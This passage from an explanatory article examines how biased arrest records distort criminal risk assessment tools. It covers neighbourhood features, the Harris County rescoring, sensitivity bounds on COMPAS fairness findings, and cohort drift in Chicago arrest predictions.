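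The two errors cancel only because the same policing produced both the past and the future arrests. They would not cancel if a tool used drug arrests to predict arrests for violence. Separate models could then correct much of the error in the drug record, to the extent that people in different groups are equally likely to be arrested for the same violent offence.

### Should the model know the neighbourhood?

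Telling the model where each person lives can make its predictions of reoffending worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in the published version (2024) of *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. This can happen even if police make more arrests per offence in some neighbourhoods, which is when including the neighbourhood seems sensible.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues start from a causal diagram with two periods, past and future, in which past behaviour influences future behaviour. In each period, arrests depend on the person's behaviour and on the neighbourhood, which stands for the level of enforcement. The neighbourhood may also influence behaviour, strongly or weakly. As evidence that the neighbourhood affects enforcement, they cite Beckett's work in Seattle and a study of speeding by Cai and colleagues. That study used mobile phone movements to measure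 actual speeding and found that the same amount of speeding led to different numbers of tickets in different neighbourhoods.

In the diagram, a past arrest has two causes, behaviour and policing, which makes it what statisticians call a *collider*. Among people with the same number of arrests, those from heavily policed neighbourhoods have probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record.

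The effect on a prediction depends on how much people in each neighbourhood usually offend. The estimates of four and eight offences used only the arrest records. Suppose instead that the neighbourhood has no influence on behaviour, and that people in both places commit four offences per period on average, though some commit far more than others. If individual rates of offending follow an exponential distribution and offences occur at random, the expected number of offences in the next period is:

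expected offences = (prior arrests + 1) / (1/4 + chance of arrest per offence)

The 1/4 comes from the average of four offences. For someone with two prior arrests, the formula gives these results:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest per offence | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Expected future offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

If a model trained on arrests included the neighbourhood, it would give the person from the heavily policed area the higher score, which is the right order for arrests but the wrong one for offences. Without the neighbourhood, the model would give both people the same score, which is also wrong for offences but doesn't reverse their order. A model trained on actual offending would use the neighbourhood to lower the score of the person from the heavily policed area.

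#### The condition for leaving a feature out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues generalise this. A developer should leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, it has no correlation with offending or its correlations with arrest and offending have opposite signs. The result applies to the average squared error of the predictions and assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the feature. Developers can calculate the correlation with arrest from their data, but they have to rely on assumptions for the correlation with offending because nobody records all offences.

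The theorem behind the condition also covers cases where the two correlations have the same sign. Suppose a model that doesn't use neighbourhood as an input gives everyone of a certain age and record a 40% risk. Half of these people come from a heavily policed area. Adding neighbourhood to the model changes the estimates to 45% for that half and 35% for the rest. The table shows how far each model's estimates are from the truth under three assumptions about actual reoffending.

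| True risk, heavily / lightly policed | Error without neighbourhood | Error with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 38% / 42% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 42% / 38% | 2 points | 3 points |
| 44% / 36% | 4 points | 1 point |

In the second row, people from the heavily policed area do pose a higher risk, but the model exaggerates the difference so much that it would be more accurate without the neighbourhood as an input. Adding the neighbourhood helps only if the true gap is more than half the gap the model introduces, which in this case means more than five points.

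### Testing the condition with simulated reoffending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two models to predict a new arrest, using records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model used age and the number of prior arrests, much as many existing tools do. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

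The county had no data on actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that each person reoffends with this probability:

P(reoffence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + prior arrests/2 + ρ × high-policing area)

The last term is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise, and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. The unknown ρ is the difference the area makes among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. For example, a 30-year-old with two prior arrests in an ordinary area has a 43% chance of reoffending. In a high-policing area, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

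When ρ was negative, the smaller model had the higher AUC for simulated reoffending. The larger model did better only when ρ was sufficiently positive. A negative ρ means that a person arrested in a heavily policed area is less likely to reoffend than someone of the same age with the same record from elsewhere, not that heavily policed areas have less crime overall.

The simulation cannot show which value of ρ is correct. It also relies on arrest data, because the researchers chose the constant and the weights for age and prior arrests to resemble those in a regression of future arrests. Simulated reoffending therefore follows much the same pattern as rearrest, except for the adjustment ρ. In the simulation, each prior arrest raises the odds of reoffending by the same factor everywhere, whereas in the two-person example an arrest indicates more offending where policing is light. A district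 with many arrests may have heavy policing, a lot of crime, or both.

The researchers tested the idea in health care, where they had a more direct measure of the true outcome. Some American health systems use a tool to choose patients for extra care. The aim is to find the sickest patients, but developers often train such tools to predict medical costs. Using synthetic data designed to resemble real patient records, including later illness, the researchers compared two models of future costs. One had 150 features, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic information. For any number of places on the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. So the condition can matter in practice, though this result is not evidence about whether neighbourhood is such a feature in criminal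 justice.

### Four scales rescored in Harris County

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They describe several ways in which biased arrest records could bias scores, but note that few researchers have tried to measure how large the effect is. Zilka and colleagues made what they believe was the first such attempt, in these steps:

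1. They took court records from 1992 to 2012 for Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and sampled 10,000 adults. The records identify individuals, so the researchers could assemble each person's history within the county.
2. They calculated each person's score on four scales. Two belong to the Public Safety Assessment, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. The others were the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3), which comes from England and Wales.
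3. They matched Black and White people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence, and compared their average scores.
4. They estimated arrest rates by race, sex and age, using the national drug survey for drug offences and drunk driving, and the National Crime Victimization Survey for property, violent and sexual offences.
5. They divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate to estimate the total number of offences. Subtracting the arrests left the hidden offences, meaning those that led to no arrest.
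6. They distributed each group's hidden offences among its members at random, with a higher chance for people who had more arrests for the same type of offence.
7. They matched people again, this time on arrests plus hidden offences, and compared the scores once more.

The table shows how much higher Black people's average scores were than White people's. The figures are percentages of each scale's range, so that scales of different lengths are comparable.

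| Scale | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offences | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 | 6.01 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 | 3.77 |
| OGRS3 | 0.54 | 4.47 | 3.93 |
| VPRAI | 2.76 | 10.72 | 7.96 |

The gaps widen for the same reason as in the two-person example. If two people have the same simulated number of offences, the one with the higher chance of arrest tends to have more of them on record, and so a higher score. On the six-category scale for any new arrest, the gap rises from 0.06 of a category to 0.36, as if the tool placed about one Black person in three a category higher than a White person with the same simulated history. The gap in OGRS3's estimated probability of reconviction rises from about 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

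The gap widened more for men than for women on all four scales, because Black and White arrest rates generally differ more among men. On the scale for any new arrest, it grew by 8.3 points among men under 30 and by 1.7 points among women in that age group. The figure for women varied so much between simulation runs that it could easily be zero.

These gaps are between people with the same simulated past, whereas a calibration test compares how often people with the same score reoffend. To read the gaps as bias, we have to assume that people of the same sex and age band who have committed the same offences are equally likely to reoffend. If other circumstances affect reoffending and differ between the groups, part of each gap could reflect a real difference in risk.

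#### The gap that arrests do not explain

Even people with similar arrest records had slightly different scores. One reason may be that the scales mostly count convictions and pending charges, so two people with the same number of arrests can score differently if prosecutors or courts handle their arrests differently.

Another possible reason is the width of the age bands, 18 to 29 and 30 or over. The scale for any new arrest adds two points for people aged 22 or younger, which nearly always moves them up one category. If the share of people that young were about five or six percentage points higher among the matched Black people, that alone would produce the gap of 1.11. The researchers do not say whether the share was higher.

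Counting convictions also changes how unequal policing affects the score. On the same scale, a felony conviction and a past sentence of incarceration together add three points, enough to move someone with no other points from category 1 to category 3. A second felony conviction of the same kind adds nothing, unless it is for violence. These points therefore depend mainly on whether police have caught a person at least once, as rearrest does. Two groups of very frequent offenders could have similar scores even if their chances of arrest per offence were very different.

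### Why the violence scale moved less

Matching on simulated offences widened the gap by 6.0 points on the Public Safety Assessment's scale for any new arrest, but by only 3.8 points on its scale for violent arrest. Zilka and colleagues think this difference is probably due to drug offences and drunk driving, for which the surveys showed large racial differences in arrest rates.

The scoring rules support this explanation. On the scale for any new arrest, a history of drug offences alone can add up to 7 of the 13 possible points: three for a pending charge, one each for a misdemeanour and a felony conviction, and two for a past sentence of incarceration. On the violence scale, the same history adds at most 2 of 7 points, one for the pending charge and one for any conviction. The other five depend on past or current violent offences. Drug enforcement therefore affects the prediction of violence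 less than the prediction of any new arrest.

The VPRAI had the widest gap of the four, and it gives drug convictions more weight. In the version the researchers calculated, one drug conviction adds two points, one for a prior conviction and one for a history of drug abuse, and nobody in the sample scored above 5. The real tool also uses outstanding warrants, employment and how long someone has lived at their address, but the county's records did not include these, so its actual gap could be wider or narrower.

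OGRS3 predicts reconviction for any offence, but its gap widened by 3.9 points, about as much as the violence scale's. The kind of reoffending a tool predicts therefore doesn't reliably show how far unequal policing affects its scores, because those scores also depend on how the tool weighs each part of the record.

### Unstable results for Hispanic people

The same method found almost no widening of the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people.

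| Scale | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| OGRS3 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| VPRAI | 0.58 | 0.19 |

(The paper's own tables put OGRS3 and the VPRAI in a different order for the two comparisons. The increases and decreases that it reports add up only with the pairing shown here.)

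These results are poor evidence that Hispanic people are unaffected. The survey of victims included too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for White offenders. The simulation therefore allowed Hispanic and other White people to differ in their chance of arrest only for drug offences and drunk driving. The court database also identified Hispanic people by their surnames, in a county where they make up about 40% of the population.

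The estimates also changed considerably with the simulation's settings. For one setting, the published figures happen to use the value that gave the smallest gaps for Hispanic people, while another method of choosing that value generally gave the largest.

### National arrest rates in a single county

Zilka and colleagues had no survey of offending in Harris County, so they applied national arrest rates there. National rates can differ between groups because police treat them differently in the same place, or because the groups live in places with different arrest rates. The difference between Memphis and Nashville shows how large the effect of place can be for assaults. If the national gap arises partly from where the groups live, it would be the wrong correction for a single county, and the true gap in Harris County could be larger or smaller.

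The researchers tested what would happen if it were larger, by multiplying all of Black people's arrest rates:

| Black arrest rates | Any new arrest | New violent arrest | OGRS3 | VPRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 7.12 | 4.65 | 4.47 | 10.72 |
| Doubled | 8.48 | 6.13 | 4.95 | 11.27 |
| Tripled | 11.12 | 7.65 | 6.59 | 14.33 |
| Multiplied by five | 14.20 | 9.70 | 8.62 | 18.22 |

They did not test smaller disparities, because they aimed to illustrate the potential harm and a smaller disparity would not add to it. Smaller disparities matter just as much for estimating the size of the bias. They are also plausible, at least for violence, since Black offenders had lower arrest rates than White offenders for robbery and assault in the police records from 16 states.

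The two surveys also measure arrest rates in different units, per incident for robbery or assault and per offender per year for drugs and drunk driving. Dividing arrests by a yearly rate gives something closer to the number of years in which people offended than to the number of offences. The simulation therefore gives a year of drug use roughly the same weight as one robbery, whether the person used drugs twice that year or every day.

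### Who receives the hidden offences

The results also depend on how the simulation distributes hidden offences within each group. For each type of offence, a person's chance of receiving one is proportional to:

average hidden offences per person in the group + ω × the person's own arrests

The setting ω controls how closely hidden offending follows the arrest record. The main results use ω = 1. In a group that averages ten hidden drug offences per person, someone with two drug arrests then has a weight of 12 and someone with none has a weight of 10, so they receive almost the same number of hidden offences. With ω = 10, the weights are 30 and 10, and the first person receives three times as many.

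A second setting, λ, is the share of a group's offences that the simulation assigns to people with an arrest record. In the main results, λ is 100%, which assumes that people who have never been arrested commit no offences. That is unlikely, and the error may differ between groups. Someone who commits four offences has a 94% chance of acquiring a record if the chance of arrest is 50% per offence, but a 68% chance if it is 25%. If White offenders have the lower chance of arrest, more of them would be missing from the court data.

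When the researchers estimated λ from data, it was generally higher for Black people, and the gaps in scores were slightly smaller. For property, violent and sexual offences, however, they based the estimate on how many people had two or more arrests. The number of repeat arrests also depends on policing, so the correction has the original problem too.

Random allocation may also widen the gap by itself. When hidden offences make up most of the total and fall almost at random, people with the same total can have very different arrest records. In the county's data, repeat arrests were more common among Black men than among White men for every property, violent and sexual offence. Matching people on a mostly random total would leave some of that difference in arrest records, and so in scores, even if both groups were equally likely to be arrested for the same offence. The paper doesn't report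 a run with equal arrest rates, which would show how much of the gap arises this way.

Zilka and colleagues varied ω from 1 to 10 and λ from 30% to 100%, and the gaps between Black and White people persisted throughout. The choice of scale made more difference than either setting. Because the gaps persisted, it is less likely that one arbitrary value produced them, although every run used the same survey rates and the same general method of allocation.

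In an earlier poster from the project, *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues used a slightly different allocation rule and tested a wider range of ω, with values up to 100. They compared people with the same score on the scale for any new arrest. At low scores, Black people had committed fewer simulated offences on average than White people, as expected if police were more likely to arrest Black people. At high scores, the results were mixed and depended strongly on ω.

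The uncertainty is greatest for high scores, which are the most likely to lead a court to detain someone. To estimate ω, researchers would need to follow many adults for years and record both their offences and their arrests. Zilka and colleagues know of no public data that would allow this.

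## How much hidden offending would overturn a fairness finding?

If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are rearrested, both groups may reoffend equally often, with reoffenders in group A twice as likely to be arrested. Alternatively, group A may reoffend twice as often, with reoffenders in both groups equally likely to be arrested. A tool that rates group A as twice the risk would be right only in the second case, but the arrest records would be the same in both.

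The same records could arise even if group B reoffended more often than group A. If 25% of group A and 50% of group B reoffended, and reoffenders had an 80% chance of arrest in group A and a 20% chance in group B, police would again rearrest 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

More data of the same kind would measure the two rearrest rates more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. Statisticians say the reoffence rate is *not identified*, meaning that different values of it would produce the same data. Choosing among the explanations requires outside evidence or an assumption.

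*Sensitivity analysis* is a way to calculate how large an error would have to be to change a conclusion. An analyst who doesn't know how many reoffenders escaped arrest can still work out how many would have had to escape it to reverse a fairness finding. If that number is implausibly large, the finding holds despite the poor data. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) traces the approach to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues, who asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer.

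### A column for hidden reoffenders

Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach to risk assessment tools in a 2020 study. They assumed that police make no false arrests and, for simplicity, that police catch every Black reoffender, so only White reoffenders are hidden. This is an extreme version of the worry that Black offenders are more likely to be arrested.

Two unknowns remain. Let H be the number of hidden White reoffenders, and K the number of them who had high ratings. With ProPublica's counts for Broward County, the table for White defendants becomes:

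| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended, no arrest | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 349 − K | K | 505 |
| Rated low risk | 1,139 − (H − K) | H − K | 461 |

The true rates follow from the table:

- predictive value = (505 + K) / 854
- false positive rate = (349 − K) / (1,488 − H)
- false negative rate = (461 + H − K) / (966 + H)

An analyst who assumes a value for H can find the lowest and highest possible values of each rate by calculating it twice, once with every hidden reoffender rated low (K = 0) and once with every one rated high (K = H, as long as H is no more than 349). For predictive value, the lower limit is always the measured figure, because counting hidden reoffenders can only change apparently wrong flags into correct ones.

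Both groups would have the same reoffence rate if 296 of the White defendants, or 12%, were hidden reoffenders. The false positive rate for White defendants would then be 349 / 1,192, or 29%, if all 296 had low ratings, and 53 / 1,192, or 4%, if all had high ratings. The measured rate is 23%.

### COMPAS error rates with 12% hidden

The other rates change too. The table shows the results for White defendants under five allocations of the 296 hidden reoffenders, alongside the recorded figures.

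| Hidden reoffenders rated high | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 74 (a quarter) | 23% | 54% | 68% |
| 148 (half) | 17% | 48% | 76% |
| 222 (three-quarters) | 11% | 42% | 85% |
| All 296 | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| *White defendants, as recorded* | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | 45% | 28% | 63% |

Fogliato and colleagues found that most allocations widen the gaps in error rates. By the formulas, the gap in false positive rates widens if more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high ratings, and the gap in false negative rates widens if fewer than 52% did. Both gaps therefore widen between 23% and 52%, and only one widens outside that range.

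Across the whole range, the highest possible false positive rate for White defendants is 29%, well below the 45% for Black defendants. Overturning ProPublica's finding would take far more hidden offending. About 710 White defendants, all with low ratings, would have to be hidden reoffenders to bring the White rate up to 45%. That is 29% of all White defendants, and it would bring the share of White defendants who reoffended to 68%. If only White reoffenders are hidden, no number of them can close the gap in false negative rates. Even if all 349 White defendants with a high rating and no new arrest had reoffended, the tool would still have missed 35% of White reoffenders, compared with 28% of Black ones. Any further hidden reoffenders would have low ratings and would raise the White figure again.

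### How few people it takes to upset calibration

The finding in COMPAS's favour is much more fragile. Fogliato and colleagues added hidden White reoffenders and tested whether people with the same score would still reoffend equally often in both groups. The table shows their results. The head counts and arrest probabilities come from ProPublica's totals.

| Hidden reoffenders as a share of White defendants | Approximate number | Implied White arrest probability | Is COMPAS calibrated to reoffence? |
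|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98 | 91% | Not under some allocations |
| 7% | 172 | 85% | Not under any allocation |

At the same risk level, recorded rearrest rates were slightly higher for Black defendants, so counting White defendants who reoffended without being rearrested would at first narrow the gap. Among people rated high risk, 33 such defendants would make the predictive values equal. With another 33, a high rating would mean more risk for a White defendant than for a Black one, and the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

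Dividing the hidden reoffenders differently between high and low ratings would close one gap but open another. At 12%, an analyst could make the predictive values match by placing 33 of the 296 among the high ratings. The other 263 would then have low ratings, and 45% of White defendants rated low would have reoffended, compared with 35% of Black defendants.

A fairness finding based on a chi-squared test takes the fewest hidden reoffenders to overturn. The test checks whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would usually produce. COMPAS failed it when as few as 20 hidden White reoffenders were added to the people who scored 8, or when 30 were spread across the scores. Either number is about 1% of the White defendants. White defendants' scores cluster at the low end of the scale, so a few extra reoffenders can greatly change the reoffending rate at a high score.

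A failed chi-squared test shows that a difference is detectable, not that it is large. With many more defendants, the small differences in the original records might have been enough to fail the test, even with no hidden reoffenders. The 7% result is more informative because it holds however the hidden reoffenders are distributed.

An error in ProPublica's files also affects the thresholds. Barenstein showed that the reporters dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept some who did. This raised the recorded two-year rearrest rate by more than 24%. The error changes predictive values but hardly affects false positive and false negative rates, so the gaps in those rates remain wide. If it inflated both groups' rearrest rates in the same proportion, the corrected gap in base rates would be about 10 percentage points, and it would close if 10% of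 White defendants were hidden reoffenders.

### A failed test in Pennsylvania

Accounting for hidden offending can also turn a failed fairness test into a pass. Fogliato and colleagues studied a second set of records, on 55,031 offenders in Pennsylvania. Police rearrested White offenders less often than their risk scores implied, so the model seemed to overestimate their risk. That overestimate disappears if the arrest records missed 6.9% of White reoffenders.

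Suppose a score implies a 40% risk of reoffending, and police rearrest 37% of the White offenders who have it. The score seems to overstate their risk. But if police caught only 93.1% of those who reoffended, then about 40% reoffended and the score was right.

The paper contains two errors about this data set. It gives the White share as 65.4%, or about 35,990 people, but a later passage gives 31,607. The 6.9% threshold is a proportion, so it doesn't by itself depend on which count is right, but any head count calculated from it could be off by more than a tenth. The later passage also says the model *under*estimates White risk, which must be a mistake, because counting hidden White reoffenders can only raise the White reoffence rate. That could cancel an overestimate but would make an underestimate worse.

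### Which allocations are plausible?

The two ends of the bounds imply strange patterns of policing. If all 296 hidden White reoffenders in Broward County had high ratings, police caught every White reoffender whom COMPAS rated low and only 63% of those it rated high. If all 296 had low ratings, police caught every White reoffender whom COMPAS rated high and 61% of those it rated low. The second pattern is easier to believe, because reoffenders with high scores are probably more likely to be arrested, but police are still unlikely to catch all of them. Fogliato and colleagues also consider the worst cases improbable.

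Two assumptions narrow the range considerably:

1. Hidden reoffenders were no more likely to have high ratings than rearrested ones. In Broward County, 52% of rearrested White defendants had them.
2. Hidden reoffenders were at least as likely to have high ratings as people who did not reoffend. With these counts, that means at least 23%.

| White defendants, 296 hidden | No assumption about ratings | With both assumptions |
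|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4% to 29% | 16% to 23% |
| False negative rate | 37% to 60% | 48% to 54% |
| Predictive value | 59% to 94% | 67% to 77% |

Within the narrower range, both error-rate gaps are at least as wide as the recorded ones, and a high rating always means more risk for a White defendant than for a Black one. The range's limits, 23% and 52%, are the turning points identified earlier, so the allocations that widen both gaps are also the ones that seem most realistic.

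Either assumption could be false. The first fails if the most active offenders are also the best at avoiding arrest. The second fails if police watch high scorers so closely that hardly any escape. With 296 hidden reoffenders, police would have to catch more than 88% of the White reoffenders with high ratings but fewer than 67% of those with low ones.

Using people's recorded characteristics can also narrow the bounds, as *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* does for a related problem. In Broward County, an analyst might allow for many hidden reoffenders among defendants with drug records, but fewer among those whose past offences are of a kind that usually leads to arrest.

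### If Black reoffenders escape arrest too

No police force catches every Black reoffender, so the simplification behind these figures is false. How much that matters depends on the measure.

Base rates of reoffence in Broward County would be equal if the share of hidden reoffenders were 12 percentage points higher among White defendants than among Black defendants. Only the difference matters, so shares of 12% and zero would equalise the rates, as would 25% and 13%.

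Calibration depends mostly on the ratio between the groups' arrest probabilities. If each group's probability is the same at every score, probabilities of 85% for White reoffenders and 100% for Black reoffenders give the same comparison as 68% and 80%. An arrest probability about 15% lower for White reoffenders than for Black reoffenders would therefore be enough to upset COMPAS's calibration, and one 6.9% lower would cancel the apparent overestimate in Pennsylvania.

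Gaps of that size do occur for drug offences. In Mitchell and Caudy's survey, White drug offenders were about 39% less likely to be arrested than Black ones. If the same people also commit other crimes for which both groups have a 50% chance of arrest, the gap shrinks to about 6%, which is close to the Pennsylvania threshold but well short of the 15% for COMPAS. But in police records from 16 states, White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. If that pattern outweighed the gap for drug offences, the overestimate of White risk in Pennsylvania would be larger than arrests suggest.

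The simplification can mislead most about the false positive rate. Suppose no White reoffenders are hidden in Broward County, but 502 Black defendants with high ratings and no new arrest did reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would then fall from 45% to 23%, the same as for White defendants, which would eliminate the gap that ProPublica reported. Those 502 people are 14% of Black defendants, and they are fewer than the 710 hidden White reoffenders it would take to close the gap by raising the White rate instead.

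This assumption is still extreme, because all 502 hidden Black reoffenders would need to have high ratings. If only 72% did, the same share as among Black defendants whom police rearrested, closing the gap would take 791 hidden Black reoffenders, and 73% of Black defendants would have reoffended. ProPublica's finding on false positives therefore withstands a lot of hidden offending, but less than the analysis with only White hidden reoffenders suggests.

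Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared the risk scores of Black defendants in the COMPAS data with those of otherwise similar people. They used three methods: reweighting the groups until their characteristics matched, pairing similar individuals, and using a machine-learning model to find groups of comparable people. The average Black defendant's score was 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method. They interpret the difference as bias caused by race, so the figure might seem to settle how much bias to assume.

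The lower figure happens to match the 12% of hidden White reoffenders that would equalise the base rates, but it measures a gap in scores between people with similar recorded characteristics, not the share of people who reoffended without an arrest. We cannot work out from that gap how many reoffenders police missed. The gap also depends on whether the comparison includes everything that affects risk, and on criminal histories that policing helped to shape. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little, and that judging this requires some idea of how biased the arrest data are.

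### Bounds without new algebra

Fogliato and colleagues derived their bounds by hand, so a different assumption would need a new derivation. In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues automated the derivation. An analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, including how the recorded outcome can differ from the true one, and sets a maximum for the share of people whose record is wrong. A computer searches for the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that fit both the data and the diagram. These bounds are valid even if the search stops early, though they may be wider than necessary.

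On the COMPAS data, the program reproduced the bounds from 2020. Fawkes and colleagues then changed the assumptions. In one version, the only errors in the records were false accusations, so no reoffender went unrecorded. They consider this less realistic for COMPAS. In another, a reoffender's chance of being recorded depended only on race. That change reduced the bounds on the false negative rate to a single value and made the other two sets of bounds much narrower, as expected from the formulas for a constant arrest probability.

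An assumption can narrow the bounds without any new data. With 296 hidden reoffenders, the false negative rate for White defendants in Broward County could be anywhere from 37% to 60%, but assuming a constant arrest probability would make it exactly 48%. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security", and advise analysts to start with as few as possible and add others one at a time.

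They also ran the analysis on 14 data sets common in fairness research, from areas such as lending, hiring, university admissions and criminal justice. For each data set, they trained three kinds of model to satisfy various fairness criteria and measured how unfair each model might really be as the share of wrong records grew. Equal predictive value was the most fragile criterion. Equal false positive and false negative rates held up somewhat better. *Demographic parity* held up best, because it requires only that each group receive high ratings equally often and so does not use the outcome.

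The measures fall in the same order in the COMPAS data. Depending on how many of the 296 hidden reoffenders the tool rated high risk, the predictive value for White defendants can vary by 35 percentage points, the false positive rate by 25 and the false negative rate by 23. Demographic parity is robust only because it doesn't depend on whether anyone reoffends, so its stability is no reason to prefer it for a tool meant to predict reoffending.

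Other flaws in the data can combine with label bias. No one can observe whether a defendant detained before trial would have reoffended if released, so a test on released defendants leaves out part of the population. Fawkes and colleagues studied such a combination using a standard data set on incomes and a model trained to have equal error rates. With at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the upper limit on the difference in error rates reached its maximum possible value. This is again a worst case, and the true difference could be small. But a test result compatible with any amount of unfairness gives a court no assurance unless someone can defend further assumptions.

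These methods all concern groups, but *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to one person's prediction. The method ranks the training labels by how much they affect that prediction and changes some of the most influential ones, up to a set limit on how many labels may be biased. It then retrains the model and checks whether the prediction changes. For a defendant with a high rating, this could show that the rating depends on a handful of other people's arrest records, though not that those records were wrong.

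## What happens when enforcement changes, or follows the predictions?

A tool calibrated to rearrest stays calibrated only while the chance of arrest for an offence stays the same. Suppose 40% of the people with a certain score reoffend and police catch half of those who do, so the score correctly gives a 20% chance of rearrest. If police later catch only a quarter and nobody behaves differently, 10% are rearrested, and the score's prediction is twice the actual rate.

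Retraining the tool on newer arrests would lower the score to 10% and restore calibration to rearrest. But a court that detains people with scores of 20% or more would then release this group, although its members are as likely to reoffend as before.

When enforcement becomes lighter, old scores overstate the chance of arrest by a larger percentage for people who offend less often. If the chance of arrest per offence falls from 3% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one arrest falls from 26% to 14% for someone who commits 10 offences, and from 95% to 78% for someone who commits 100. The old scores would be 87% too high for the first person and 22% too high for the second.

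A change in enforcement for only one offence can also affect groups unequally. Suppose police rearrest 20% of the people in each of two groups, and the tool predicts this correctly. Half of those rearrested in group A have only drug arrests, compared with a fifth in group B. If the chance of a drug arrest halves for everyone, the rearrest rate falls to 15% in group A and 18% in group B. The tool now overpredicts by 33% for group A and 11% for group B, so it fails a calibration test that it used to pass.

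### Predictions for Chicagoans born a decade apart

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well predictions apply from one generation to the next. The researchers used data on 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago children first studied in the mid-1990s. They trained models to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24 using participants born between 1979 and 1988, then applied the models to participants born in the mid-1990s.

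One model used six standard risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35, including neighbourhood conditions. In the table, a calibration slope of 1 means predictions match arrests on average, and a slope of 0.5 means arrests are half as common as predicted.

| | Six risk factors | 35 risk factors |
|---|---|---|
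| Calibration slope, older participants | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger participants | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction for younger participants | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older / younger participants | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

When the six-factor model predicted a 40% chance of arrest for younger participants, about 21% were arrested. Adding arrests at age 17 or 18 as a predictor of later arrest reduced the overprediction to 67% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger one.

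Both models overpredicted arrest for Black participants, Latino participants, and a combined group of White and other participants. With six risk factors, the overprediction ranged from 67% to 122% across the groups. Outdated predictions could therefore also distort comparisons between racial groups, though these groups were small and some of the variation may be due to chance.

Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have fixed the models, because the relationship between risk factors and arrest had also changed. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with lower odds of arrest among older participants but higher odds among younger ones. When models trained on each generation ranked the younger participants by risk, on average only 53% of those in one model's top quarter were also in the other's. Montana and colleagues attribute this to social change,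 but small samples probably contributed, since there were only 378 younger participants (Sampson, Kirk and Bucci, 2022, *Cohort Profile*).

The sample represents the general population, so the error could be different for people on bail or parole. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, sorted the same participants by their pattern of arrests. Among older participants, 21% had a moderate number of arrests, compared with 9% of younger ones. The shares with frequent arrests differed much less, at 4.9% and 3.7%. Overprediction of whether someone will be arrested at all might therefore be smaller for people with long records.

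Developers often leave ten years or more between updates to their tools. Montana and colleagues give the example of New York City, which used a 2003 tool for predicting missed court dates until 2020 without updating it.

### Less crime or less enforcement?

The Chicago models predict arrest and include no measure of offending, so their errors cannot show why arrests fell. In an earlier analysis, Neil and Sampson attributed about half of the difference between the generations to changes in law enforcement and the other half mainly to changes in behaviour, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates* (2021). If the same split applied to the six-factor model, changes in enforcement alone would have made it overpredict arrest by about a third.

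Whether people committed fewer crimes or police made fewer arrests for the same conduct, the old model overstated the risk of arrest. It overstated the risk of offending only to the extent that people committed fewer crimes, so the two causes have different implications for a court.

There is separate evidence for a change in behaviour and a change in enforcement. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), Sampson says gun use was about twice as common in the older generation, which points to a real change in behaviour. Sampson also says drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat, and that arrests for public disorder fell by more than 90%. In an essay for Vital City, Sampson puts the fall in drug arrests at 90% by 2020, so its exact size is uncertain.

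Montana and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left out drug arrests, so drug enforcement cannot be the main reason for the models' errors. The test does not rule out other changes in enforcement, because the remaining arrests included those for public disorder, which also depend heavily on what officers choose to pursue.

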